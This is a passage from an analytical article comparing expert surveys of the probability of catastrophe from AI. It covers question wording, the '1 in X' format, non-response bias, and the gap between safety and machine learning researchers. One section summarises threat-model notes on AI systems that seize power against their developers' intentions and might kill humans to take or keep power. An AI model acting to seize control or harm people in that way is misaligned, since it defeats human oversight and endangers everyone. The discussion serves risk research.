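The question covers catastrophes from any cause, not only AI, which affected at least one answer. The respondent thought complete extinction was fairly hard to bring about, and said most of their probability came from indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Their estimate therefore only partly reflects their view of the risk from AI.

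The organisers left "disempowerment" undefined, and respondents used their own definitions. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer exist. Another counted only futures in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive. Under that definition, deliberately handing the world to a successor species that shared many human values wouldn't count, even if AI systems made all the decisions. Someone who had the same expectations about the future but counted any permanent loss of human control should give a higher probability than either respondent.

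It is unknown how much of the 25% is for extinction, but an exchange under the published results shows how much lower an estimate for extinction can be than one for AI takeover. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guessed that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction. Greenblatt's guess counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover, so the chance of extinction within the decade would be lower.

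Respondents agreed much more about when AGI would arrive than about how dangerous the century would be. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of jobs in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines can account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Most of the disagreement about risk must be about what happens once AGI exists, or about what counts as disempowerment.

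The answers on priorities suggest that the probability question didn't fully cover a risk these respondents care about. When asked which risks the community should put more resources into, 43 of the 59 chose "more" or "much more" for AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. This was the strongest preference in the survey. For takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, respondents leaned very slightly towards spending less. These answers show where respondents thought extra resources would help, not which danger they thought was bigger. Still, a dictator who used AI to seize permanent power wouldn't clearly count as "human disempowerment", so some respondents may have left one of their main worries out of their estimate.

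### Whose views the summit represents

The organisers described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in the existential risk and AI safety communities. A commenter named Jan objected that the organisers had chosen people partly because they agreed with a particular set of views. He associated those views with effective altruism and with two offices that house many effective altruist organisations, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He said the organisers then told attendees to read memos by some of the most central people in that group, polled the attendees, and presented the results as what the field's leaders think. He estimated that the invitees represent perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

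One of the organisers replied that it was fair to call the group selected for its views, since the event was about existential risk, but thought that Jan overstated the influence of the memos. The organisers had highlighted some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. The organiser added that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any memos, but didn't have full data on this.

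Another commenter thought this reply missed Jan's point, because several groups care about existential risk but don't share the outlook Jan described. The commenter named five: people around MIRI, people around the campaign group Pause AI, academic machine learning researchers, researchers who study the social and political side of AI safety, and people around Anthropic. An attendee answered that about two and a half of the five were decently represented.

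The complaint about the memos matters more for the spending questions than for the 25% estimate of extinction or disempowerment. Jan gave the example of widely read memos that promoted AI-enabled human takeover as a priority, which could well have raised its score. There is less reason to think that reading them changed anyone's estimate of extinction or disempowerment by much.

The complaint about invitations is relevant to the 25% median, but it isn't clear whether the guest list raised or lowered it. A summit with more people from MIRI or Pause AI would probably have had a higher median, since MIRI's staff gave much higher answers in 2021 than staff at the other organisations. More academic machine learning researchers would probably have lowered it. The 25% is reasonable evidence about one influential part of the safety field, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

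### Recent surveys without a probability

Two other recent surveys included safety researchers but produced no estimate comparable to the 25%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about ten of whom were safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but Field asked about risk by having people rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

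The safety researchers gave an average rating of 4.7 to the statement that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They gave 1.6 to the statement that people generally overstate those risks, and 1.3 to the statement that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly. All nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven safety researchers rated the statements. They clearly take the risk seriously, but someone who puts it at 5% and someone who puts it at 90% could both strongly agree that researchers should be concerned.

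In July 2026, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, put disputed statements to a panel of 14 people whom they described as alignment researchers, and then to readers of an online forum. The panel included the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. The topics included whether current AI systems can suffer and whether tests of AI behaviour will become useless once systems can recognise them. One reader declined to take part because he thought the statements were too vague for a probabilistic forecast. He said his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on the definitions.

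## How much do wording, answer scale and choice of organisations change the number?

The 2020 and 2021 safety surveys gave medians of 10% and 30% for what looks like nearly the same outcome, although the surveyors contacted four of the same organisations only nine months apart. Measured by odds ratio, the two groups of safety researchers differ more from each other (3.9) than the 2020 group differs from machine learning researchers (2.1), whose figure was 5%.

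The broader question also has the lower median. Bensinger's question, with a median of 30%, covered futures that go badly because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended. The 2020 question, with a median of 10%, covered those futures and also war, deliberate misuse and other mistakes in how humanity handles AI, so its median should be higher. Respondents in 2020 put roughly half of the risk on AI systems with the wrong goals, so the part of their 10% that matches Bensinger's question is something like 5%, which makes the discrepancy even bigger.

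When the 2021 results came out, Sam Clarke and Bensinger publicly discussed whether wording, answer options, the choice of people, the surveyor's influence or chance could help explain them. A reader who kept a database of published risk estimates ranked the results about fourth highest of 15 or so, though many of the others came from people at the same organisations. None of the proposed explanations seemed to him to have a large enough effect.

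Chance is probably the weakest explanation for the gap between the means, which were 23% in 2020 and 40% in 2021. The gap would be almost two standard errors even if every answer had been either 0% or 100%. Real answers were much less extreme, so chance is an even less likely explanation.

### Two phrases for one outcome

Clarke thought the two surveys were meant to describe basically the same outcome, but that a future worth "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", which some respondents may have read as extinction.

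Bensinger's phrase could also have pushed answers up. One person who had taken the 2020 survey argued that questions comparing the future with its full potential should get especially high probabilities, because people are unlikely to set things up perfectly and small early differences could have huge effects later. Bensinger replied that he had deliberately avoided a question that would count any shortfall from the maximum. Losing one galaxy, for example, would be far too small a loss to meet his 10% threshold.

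The philosopher Toby Ord sets a much stricter threshold, defining an existential catastrophe as one in which the greater part of humanity's potential is gone and very little remains. Bensinger accepted that his own threshold was unusual, and guessed that his respondents had used something closer to Ord's. At least one of them didn't know whether to count a future that is far better than the present but could have been drastically better still, or only one in which we destroy the world. This respondent answered 20% as a compromise, and would have given a lower number if only destroying the world counted.

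How a respondent interprets a question can change their answer by more than the whole gap between the surveys. In an extreme case, the respondent who answered 50% to Bensinger's intentions question would have said 15% on a narrower reading, a 5.7-fold difference in odds. When AI Impacts randomly gave machine learning researchers different versions of its extinction question, naming loss of control as the cause raised the mean by only three to five percentage points. But those versions all described the same outcome. Rewording the cause seems to matter much less than leaving people unsure which futures to count.

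The 2020 question was similarly ambiguous because it included futures in which humanity survives but makes poor use of AI. A reader complained that this mixed the risk of using AI too much with the risk of using it too little. Clarke and colleagues defended combining them, since humanity could avoid either catastrophe by making different decisions about AI, but agreed that the instructions should have explained this. Respondents who didn't realise that the risk of using AI too little counted would have left it out, which again would make the 2020 median too low.

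### A list of percentages or an empty box

Respondents in 2020 chose from a list of 33 percentages ranging from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10%, and only two were above 90%. Bensinger instead had respondents enter their own number in an empty box.

Bensinger thought that so many fine gradations at the low end led respondents to think low answers were normal. The low options also came first, and he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to see numbers as high as 65% or 80%. He suspected that the order didn't matter much, though it could have made people start from a tiny number and adjust upwards.

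The middle option on the list was 20%, so a respondent who ticked options at random would go above 20% as often as below it. Random numbers typed between 0 and 100 would have a median of 50%. People who are very unsure of their answer have the most reason to use the list as a guide, and many respondents in 2020 said they were very unsure about the scenarios.

Still, letting people type their own number doesn't by itself produce high answers. Machine learning researchers did this in the AI Impacts survey, and their median answer was 5%. The list didn't stop anyone from choosing 30% or any higher multiple of five. It could have led an unsure person to choose 10% instead of 15% or 20%, but it's hard to see how it would make someone who believed 30% choose 10%.

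Survey length may also have affected the estimates. Bensinger's survey had only two questions, so he could imagine it reaching people who were too busy or not interested enough in the topic to finish the longer one. It is unclear whether such people would give higher or lower estimates.

### MIRI and everyone else

People from MIRI made up a much larger share of the 2021 respondents. Among those who named an employer, 5 of 27 (19%) worked there, compared with 1 of 43 (2%) in 2020. They gave by far the highest answers to the intentions question:

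| Respondents in 2021 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 70% | 80% |
| No employer given | 35% | 45% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 21% |
| Everyone except MIRI and those who gave no employer | 26% | 28% |
| All respondents | 30% | 40% |

MIRI staff seem to have made up so much of the sample because many of them were on Bensinger's list, not because they were unusually keen to answer. They were 15% of the people who received the survey, not far below their share of the respondents who named an employer.

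The 17 people who gave no employer might include more MIRI staff, so Bensinger also calculated the results without them. The median for the remaining 22 people was 26%, which he still found surprisingly high. MIRI doesn't explain the difference between the medians, because going from 30% to 26% only lowers the odds ratio against the 2020 survey from 3.9 to 3.2.

The choice of organisations explains more of the difference between the means. Without the five people from MIRI, the 2021 mean would fall from 40% to about 35%. Without the people who gave no employer either, it would fall to 28%, only five points above the 2020 mean. This comparison slightly favours this explanation, because the 2020 mean still includes everyone who gave no employer.

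The 2020 answers were more skewed than the 2021 answers, so the two surveys have similar means but different medians. For the 22 people left in the 2021 survey, the median and mean were almost equal. The main open question is therefore why so many people gave low answers in 2020.

The choice of organisations may partly explain the difference. Clarke and his co-authors invited people from a wider range of organisations, which Bensinger thought gave them fewer AI researchers and more people from groups whose main focus isn't AGI. His own survey added OpenAI and DeepMind, though none of his respondents named DeepMind as their employer.

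Low answers were common at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that received both surveys. At least five people there answered about 10% to 15% to Bensinger's intentions question. If many of the smaller groups in the 2020 survey held similar views, that could explain the low median, but nobody has published the 2020 results by organisation, so this can't be checked.

The two surveys also selected people within organisations differently. Only the 2020 survey asked for people with their own considered views on existential risk. Bensinger guessed that it therefore reached more people who had spent a day carefully working out a probability but mainly worked in another field, such as biosecurity, while his own survey reached more people who worked on AI alignment every day without thinking much about forecasts.

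### The influence of the person asking

Bensinger decided to run his survey after an online argument in which he criticised an analysis for giving a low probability to a class of AI risks. He warned that people who had followed the argument might have anchored on it, giving answers closer to the numbers they had seen. His own well-known views could have had a similar effect, since he must have been able to see at least some respondents' names.

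Social pressure can also lower people's estimates. The respondent who objected to questions about full potential had felt uneasy about answering 65% in 2020 when he expected reputable colleagues to say 10%. He gave his real answer anyway, but others may not have. Bensinger pointed out that researchers sound like sober scientists if they call a risk unlikely but worth attention, and like doomsday prophets if they call it likely. Someone who worried about this in 2020 might have felt freer to give a high number to a surveyor whose own estimate was known to be high.

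The reader with the database wasn't convinced. If people gave low estimates to avoid looking strange, anonymous surveys should produce higher numbers than public statements, but three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower numbers than Bensinger's. The mean among OpenAI respondents was only 21%, which doesn't suggest that he raised everyone's estimates either.

To separate these causes, a survey would have to randomly assign people from the same group to each combination of the two questions and two answer formats. The mix of organisations is the only explanation for which there are figures, and MIRI's share accounts for little of the gap between the medians. Most likely, the wording, the list and the wider choice of organisations each lowered the 2020 median somewhat, and Bensinger's reputation slightly raised the median in his survey. The safety surveys' results of 10% in 2020,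 30% in 2021 and 25% in 2026 therefore don't show that worry rose sharply and then fell slightly.

### From takeover to extinction

The same beliefs can lead to very different probabilities for AI takeover and human extinction. Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35%. If extinction follows 25% of takeovers, as Ryan Greenblatt guesses, the chance that such a takeover happens and eventually leads to extinction is about 9%.

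Shlegeris's estimates of 35% for takeover and 9% for extinction differ by an odds ratio of about 5.4. That is nearly as large as the ratio of 6.3 between the safety researchers' 25% in 2026 and the machine learning researchers' 5%. A journalist who quoted both of Shlegeris's estimates could give the impression that they came from two people in opposing camps.

Greenblatt explains where the 25% comes from in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. By takeover he means that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. He thinks extinction could then come about in three ways:

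- The AI systems expand industry so far that Earth becomes uninhabitable, for example because they boil the oceans. He gives extinction by this route a 15% chance.
- They actively want to kill people, or to change them in ways that amount to death (4%).
- They kill everyone in order to take power or keep it (5%, if industrial expansion hasn't already done so).

The first number would be much higher if Greenblatt expected AI systems to be completely indifferent to people. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a very slight wish to keep humans alive, either because they cared a little themselves or because someone else with power, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. Even a wish that slight might be enough, because he estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the systems' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth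 of the resources they could eventually reach.

Greenblatt gives about a 20% chance that a slight wish would still fail, because several AI systems couldn't agree to slow an industrial race or were so impatient that even a month's delay mattered to them. Multiplying the 85% chance that slight motives are present by the 80% chance that they are sufficient gives his estimate of roughly 70% for both. He then lowers the risk a little further because the AI systems might care about humans more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly.

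An AI takeover that leaves some people alive could still be horrific. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die in a takeover, on average, with roughly half of those expected deaths coming from cases where everyone dies.

Other people make very different guesses. One reader gave at most a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care about humans even a little. Greenblatt thinks that everyone would die if the systems had no motive to keep people alive. Together, these views imply that at least 85% of takeovers end in extinction, which would turn Shlegeris's 35% into about 30% instead of 9%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks that humans would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as a by-product of industrial growth.

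People disagree so much about this step that no standard factor exists for converting a survey's estimate of "extinction or disempowerment" into an estimate of extinction alone. Taking a quarter of the 2026 summit survey's 25% would assume that all the respondents share Greenblatt's view and that every case of disempowerment they had in mind was a takeover by AI.

The machine learning researchers' estimate would also fall. AI Impacts sees some evidence that only a small part of it is for literal extinction, since some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. It also warns that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. A question about extinction alone could therefore lower both groups' answers without narrowing the gap between them.

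### Answering "1 in X"

All the surveys so far asked for percentages. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found that members of the public gave answers hundreds of thousands of times lower when they had to express the risk another way.

The experiment was a side project of a forecasting tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger and colleagues first asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

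They then surveyed the same pool of people again and showed them a list of ten events with their probabilities. The list ranged from a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), through being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000), to a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Times lower |
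|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The typical respondent to the first survey put the probability of AI wiping out humanity at about 2% to 3%, while the typical respondent to the second thought it a third as likely as a random baby becoming president.

Karger and colleagues introduced the "1 in X" format and the examples of rare events together, so it isn't clear which change mattered. The format may suggest small probabilities because people mostly see it used for lotteries and freak accidents, or the examples may have lowered the answers. Readers of the announcement proposed testing this by showing one group the rare events as percentages and another group common events in the "1 in X" format, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

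A later test suggests that the examples had a strong effect. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, Karger said that his team repeated the survey without the rarest events on the list, and several people then gave the lowest probability that remained. They may not have known how small their number was, or they may have used it to mean that the risk was tiny. Either way, their answers depended on which probability was lowest on the list.

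Karger thinks people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example was Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. As he recalled it, an interviewer asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, and she said she was an optimist, so not zero, but maybe 15%. That is higher than the median in the 2020 safety survey.

Examples can raise an estimate as well as lower it, and they can make it more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger doesn't know whether examples help on average, and estimates of human extinction can't be checked against statistics in the same way because it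 has never happened.

The "1 in X" format can also mislead people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of how to present numbers to the public, advises against using it for comparisons because readers sometimes take the larger number for the larger risk, and think that 1 in 700 is a higher chance than 1 in 500. The lower answers in the second survey therefore aren't necessarily closer to what people believe.

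AI Impacts doubts that machine learning researchers write 5% when they mean something tiny. Someone who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, and those who wrote 10% or 50% are unlikely to have meant a tiny probability. AI Impacts adds that, as far as it knows, the effect has been found only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI don't give lower answers than others. If people cut their estimates as soon as they compared them with other rare events, those researchers should have done so already.

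The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because the public's median for extinction from any cause was also 5% and still fell to 1 in 15 million. The high answers are better evidence, at least for the researchers who gave them. The last argument also has a gap, because people who conclude that the risk is negligible may stop thinking about it and so never be counted among those who have thought about it a lot.

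A staff member at the Forecasting Research Institute also expected a smaller effect among experts, because most experts in the tournament had formed a view before they were asked. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still matter. If the format lowered experts' answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, a median of 5% would become 0.005%. As of September 2024, Karger's team hadn't run the experiment on experts.

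If asking for "1 in X" instead of a percentage affects researchers' answers, it probably affects the two groups unequally. Many safety researchers have had a number in mind for years and would just convert it, for example from 25% to 1 in 4. Machine learning researchers who have hardly thought about the question have no number to convert, so their answers could fall much further. The "1 in X" format might well widen the gap between the groups.

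## Do the machine learning surveys represent the field?

If the 5% median is wrong, every comparison based on it is wrong too. The odds implied by the summit attendees' 25% are 6.3 times those implied by 5%. If the typical machine learning researcher's estimate were actually 2%, the ratio would be about 16, and if it were 10%, the ratio would be 3.

### The 85% who didn't answer

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 took part. A reader commenting on Grace's summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), objected that many AI researchers don't seem very worried about AI. Those researchers may never have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered differently from those who took part.

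We can work out how different the answers would have to be. Among respondents, 57.8% gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%. The median for everyone AI Impacts reached is at least 5% only if half or more of them would have done the same. If x is the share of non-respondents who would have, the break-even point is:

0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × x = 50%, so x ≈ 48.6%

The true median is below 5% if fewer than about 48.6% of the non-respondents would have answered 5% or more. That threshold is only nine percentage points below the share of respondents who gave such an answer, and differences of this size exist within the field. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their area, for example, the share was 48.0%. If the non-respondents would have answered as this group did, the true median is slightly under 5%.

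Respondents and non-respondents would have to differ much more for the true median to be zero. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some chance to both the best and the worst outcome, so at least 64% gave some chance to the worst. The true median would be zero only if about 47% or fewer of non-respondents did the same, a difference of at least 16 points.

The median could also be too low. On the any-cause question about extinction or disempowerment, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. If 51% of the non-respondents would also have answered 10% or more, the median for the whole group would be 10%.

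We therefore can't tell from the response rate alone whether the true median is a little under 5%, exactly 5%, or 10%. To narrow this down, we need to know why some researchers didn't answer.

### Reasons for not answering

AI Impacts' main reply is that most people who declined the survey didn't know it would ask about risk, because the invitation didn't mention it. People who deleted the email were probably busy, and deleting it isn't evidence of their views on extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who email her asking for more work.

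Some recipients could have guessed the topic from the emails, which linked to past surveys and named some of the organisers. By 2023, many researchers had also taken the survey before or read about it. AI Impacts doubts that this mattered much, because in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of the project, the response rate was higher and the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was the same 5%.

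There is also some weaker evidence from 2022, when Grace sent invitations under various logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and some with no logo. Response rates were similar across logos, at 8–9% before reminders. Grace doesn't consider this a careful experiment, and similar response rates don't prove that the same kinds of people responded.

People who opened the survey could view three pages before answering anything, and the third mentioned human extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. AI Impacts considers this too few to matter much, and thinks many of them left before the third page. But if all of them would have given the worst outcome less than 5%, including them would lower the share giving it at least 5% from 57.8% to about 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%. It's very unlikely that they all left for that reason, but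 the calculation shows how close the median is to falling below 5%.

In 2023, about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts worked out how much missing answers could have skewed the median in the worst case. If the 5% who quit were the least worried of all, and the least worried 5% of those remaining skipped the extinction question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

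This defence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. In the same worst case, the true median for questions at the end of the survey would be the answer at about the 31st percentile, probably well below 5%. Answers to the direct extinction questions hardly changed when the completion rate rose to 95%, so the worst case probably didn't happen. However, unworried people quitting may help explain the higher mean on the general question in 2022.

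Some people refuse to take the surveys because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link that people could use to explain why they were declining, and 12 people out of tens of thousands did. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down and long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems".

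AI Impacts says this could mean that about 10% of non-respondents refuse for such reasons, though it thinks the true figure is lower. It says even 10% would have only a small effect, which is correct for the median. If 10% of non-respondents were refusers who would all have answered below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents, 52% of non-respondents would have answered 5% or more, which is above the break-even point of 48.6%. The median would fall below 5% only if refusers made up at least about 16% of non-respondents. Two out of twelve is 17%, but a sample of twelve is far too small to distinguish 10% from 16%, or even from 40%.

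AI Impacts also found the same median for extinction or disempowerment, 5%, in the full sample and among respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People with a strong interest in AI risk therefore can't account for the 5% median.

However, this check covers people who are indifferent to the topic, but people who are hostile to it may be more likely to refuse. A researcher who has studied the arguments for extinction risk and rejected them would report having thought about it a lot, and has more reason to boycott the survey than someone who has never considered it. It is therefore quite possible that the true median is somewhat below 5%, though a median near zero would require far more boycotters than there is any sign of.

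### Safety researchers among the respondents

AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take the survey. A few people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had received an invitation.

AI safety researchers probably make up well below 10.3% of the sample. That is the share of respondents, about 290 people, who said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer the survey explained as "This has been a particular interest of mine". Anyone who works on AI risk full time would presumably choose that answer, but so would some people who just find the subject interesting.

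Even if all of these people were safety researchers, they wouldn't account for the 5% median. If every one of them gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance and we removed them all, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given it at least 5%, so the median would still be at least 5%. That majority is smaller than in the full sample, though, so a smaller additional bias could bring the median below 5%.

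### Groups that answered less often

To see who was missing, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents in 2023 and looked up public information about them. They compared gender, region, citations, the year people started their PhD, and whether they worked in a university or a company. Four groups stood out:

| Group | Response rate relative to average | How their answers differ | Effect of their absence on the estimated risk |
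|---|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% | Same median as academics (5%) | Little or none |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme, in both directions | Slightly too high |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59.0% gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, compared with 57.8% overall | Little or none |
| People who did undergraduate study in Asia | 84% | Median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for North America and Europe | Slightly too low |

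Women's lower response rate must have had only a small effect on the results, because women were only about one in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted. At 66% of the average response rate, they would be about 7% of respondents instead of 10%. Even if the share of women who gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5% were 20 percentage points lower than the share of men, correcting the imbalance would lower the overall share by less than one percentage point.

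People who studied in Asia responded at closer to the average rate, but they are a larger group and more worried. AI Impacts points out that this bias is the opposite of the one critics complain about, since surveying more of these people would make AI look riskier.

Mitchell suspected that surveys like this one attract junior researchers, who get less email, and so miss some of the field's expertise. Prominent researchers, as measured by citations, did respond less often, but those who responded gave typical answers.

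These comparisons can only correct for characteristics that someone can look up. Two researchers of the same age, in the same country and at the same company can disagree completely about extinction, and their web pages wouldn't show which of them ignored the survey email. AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is to offer some people much more than $50. If the extra money persuaded reluctant people to take part and they gave lower estimates, that would be good evidence that the 5% is too high.

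Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts doesn't invite authors from FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI and its effects on society. Paying people more wouldn't solve this, because researchers who publish only at those conferences aren't invited. Many of them study harms that AI is already causing, so including them might well lower the median.

### Dietterich's objection to the questions

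Thomas Dietterich, who read the questions and declined to take part, thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, because not every AI researcher believes this will happen. He told Scientific American that almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions.

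The general question about good and bad outcomes does assume that such machines will exist. It was also apparently the only question respondents couldn't skip, so anyone who thought such machines impossible had to accept the assumption or quit the survey. But the three questions about extinction or disempowerment don't require the assumption. If it explained the high answers, the medians for those three questions should have been below the general question's 5%, and none was.

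Dietterich's wider and stronger objection is that repeatedly asking about extinction can give respondents the impression that experts take it seriously, and they may raise their answers to match. AI Impacts says half of the respondents got a question about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. Because the survey assigned questions at random, comparing that half's later answers with everyone else's would show whether the order matters.

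Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI extinction. AI Impacts adds that it pays much of the money it raises for the survey to respondents, to reduce non-response bias. Neither reply rules out slanted wording, but readers can check for it because AI Impacts publishes all its questions.

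Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. AI Impacts agrees that the answers aren't reliable forecasts. That is a reason not to treat 5% as the real chance of disaster, but it doesn't show that researchers believe a different figure.

### The survey in which 3% named existential risk

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) thought that AI Impacts' framing undermined the value of its findings, and ran a different kind of survey in June and July 2024. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they asked people to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. They sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, placing some in up to three.

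The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, who did most of the sorting, is subtitled "Our survey suggests not".

The 3% is compatible with a median probability of 5%, because researchers named their biggest worry in one survey and estimated the probability of extinction in the other. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will someday wipe out humanity, and is almost certain that it will flood the next election with fake videos, may well name misinformation as her biggest worry because it is more likely and much closer. She wouldn't be among the 3%, even though her estimate matches the median. Conversely, someone who puts extinction at only 1% might still name it as their biggest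 worry, because so much is at stake.

AI Impacts' respondents gave a median estimate of 5%, but they ranked a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals only seventh among eleven dangers.

The 3% also depends on where the UCL team drew the line between categories. Karanam writes that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group (4.0%) worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. Another 1.0% of answers were about disempowerment, and AI Impacts might well count one of these, about the "eventual disempowerment of humans", alongside extinction. The categories for advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) probably include some similar worries. With the 3%, these five categories add up to 12%, though the true total is lower if some answers were in more than one category.

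Other results from the survey are consistent with a low but real probability of disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, while 9% thought the risks are greater. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% could be in either group. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, researchers also thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

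O'Donovan and colleagues go further, concluding that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. What respondents worry about most is weak evidence for this, especially since 51% of them agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Another 24% disagreed, which supports Dietterich's point that many researchers don't assume very powerful AI will be built.

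The team also argued that asking experts for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are. A median alone does hide this, but AI Impacts also publishes the spread of answers, which is very wide. The UCL survey is better at showing what researchers think about when nobody has suggested extinction to them. It can't provide a median probability of extinction because the team didn't ask researchers for probabilities.

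### Comparing the response rates

The two teams have each published a response rate, but the figures don't count the same thing. O’Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which is the share of invited people who started the survey. AI Impacts credits them with only 4%, roughly the share whose answers they analysed, and compares this with its own 15%, the share who answered at least one question. Comparing the surveys stage by stage is fairer:

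| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Started | 2,778 (15%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (14%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Answered the question on extremely bad outcomes (AI Impacts) or the top worry (UCL) | 2,704 (15%) | 3,718 (3.7%) |

AI Impacts left out failed email addresses when it calculated its response rate. UCL counted its whole mailing list, so its response rates may be slightly too low. The UCL team also analysed only 4,260 of the 5,318 finished surveys, those from people who had ticked a consent box.

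AI Impacts probably got a higher response rate than the UCL team because it offered $50 and the UCL team offered nothing. It also had fewer people to contact. An analysis of 199 online surveys that AI Impacts cites found a median response rate of 26%, but suggests a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, AI Impacts' response rate was good and the UCL team's was somewhat low, though a normal response rate doesn't guarantee that the people who answered are typical of the field.

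The UCL team did survey a broader group. It invited a random sample of the 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, including scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool. But O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of AI researchers. Anyone who rejects the 5% because 85% of researchers didn't answer has even more reason to reject the 3%, since about 96% of the people the UCL team invited didn't say what worries them most.

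## How large is the gap when the most similar questions are paired?

The widest gap in these surveys is between machine learning researchers' median of 5% and safety researchers' median of 30%, an odds ratio of 8.1. But the 5% is for extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, while the 30% is for a future worth drastically less because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended. Pairing each safety question with the most similar machine learning question lowers the odds ratio to between 2.1 and 6.3.

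| Pair | Machine learning median (mean) | Safety median (mean) | Ratio of medians | Ratio of means | Odds ratio of medians | Remaining mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
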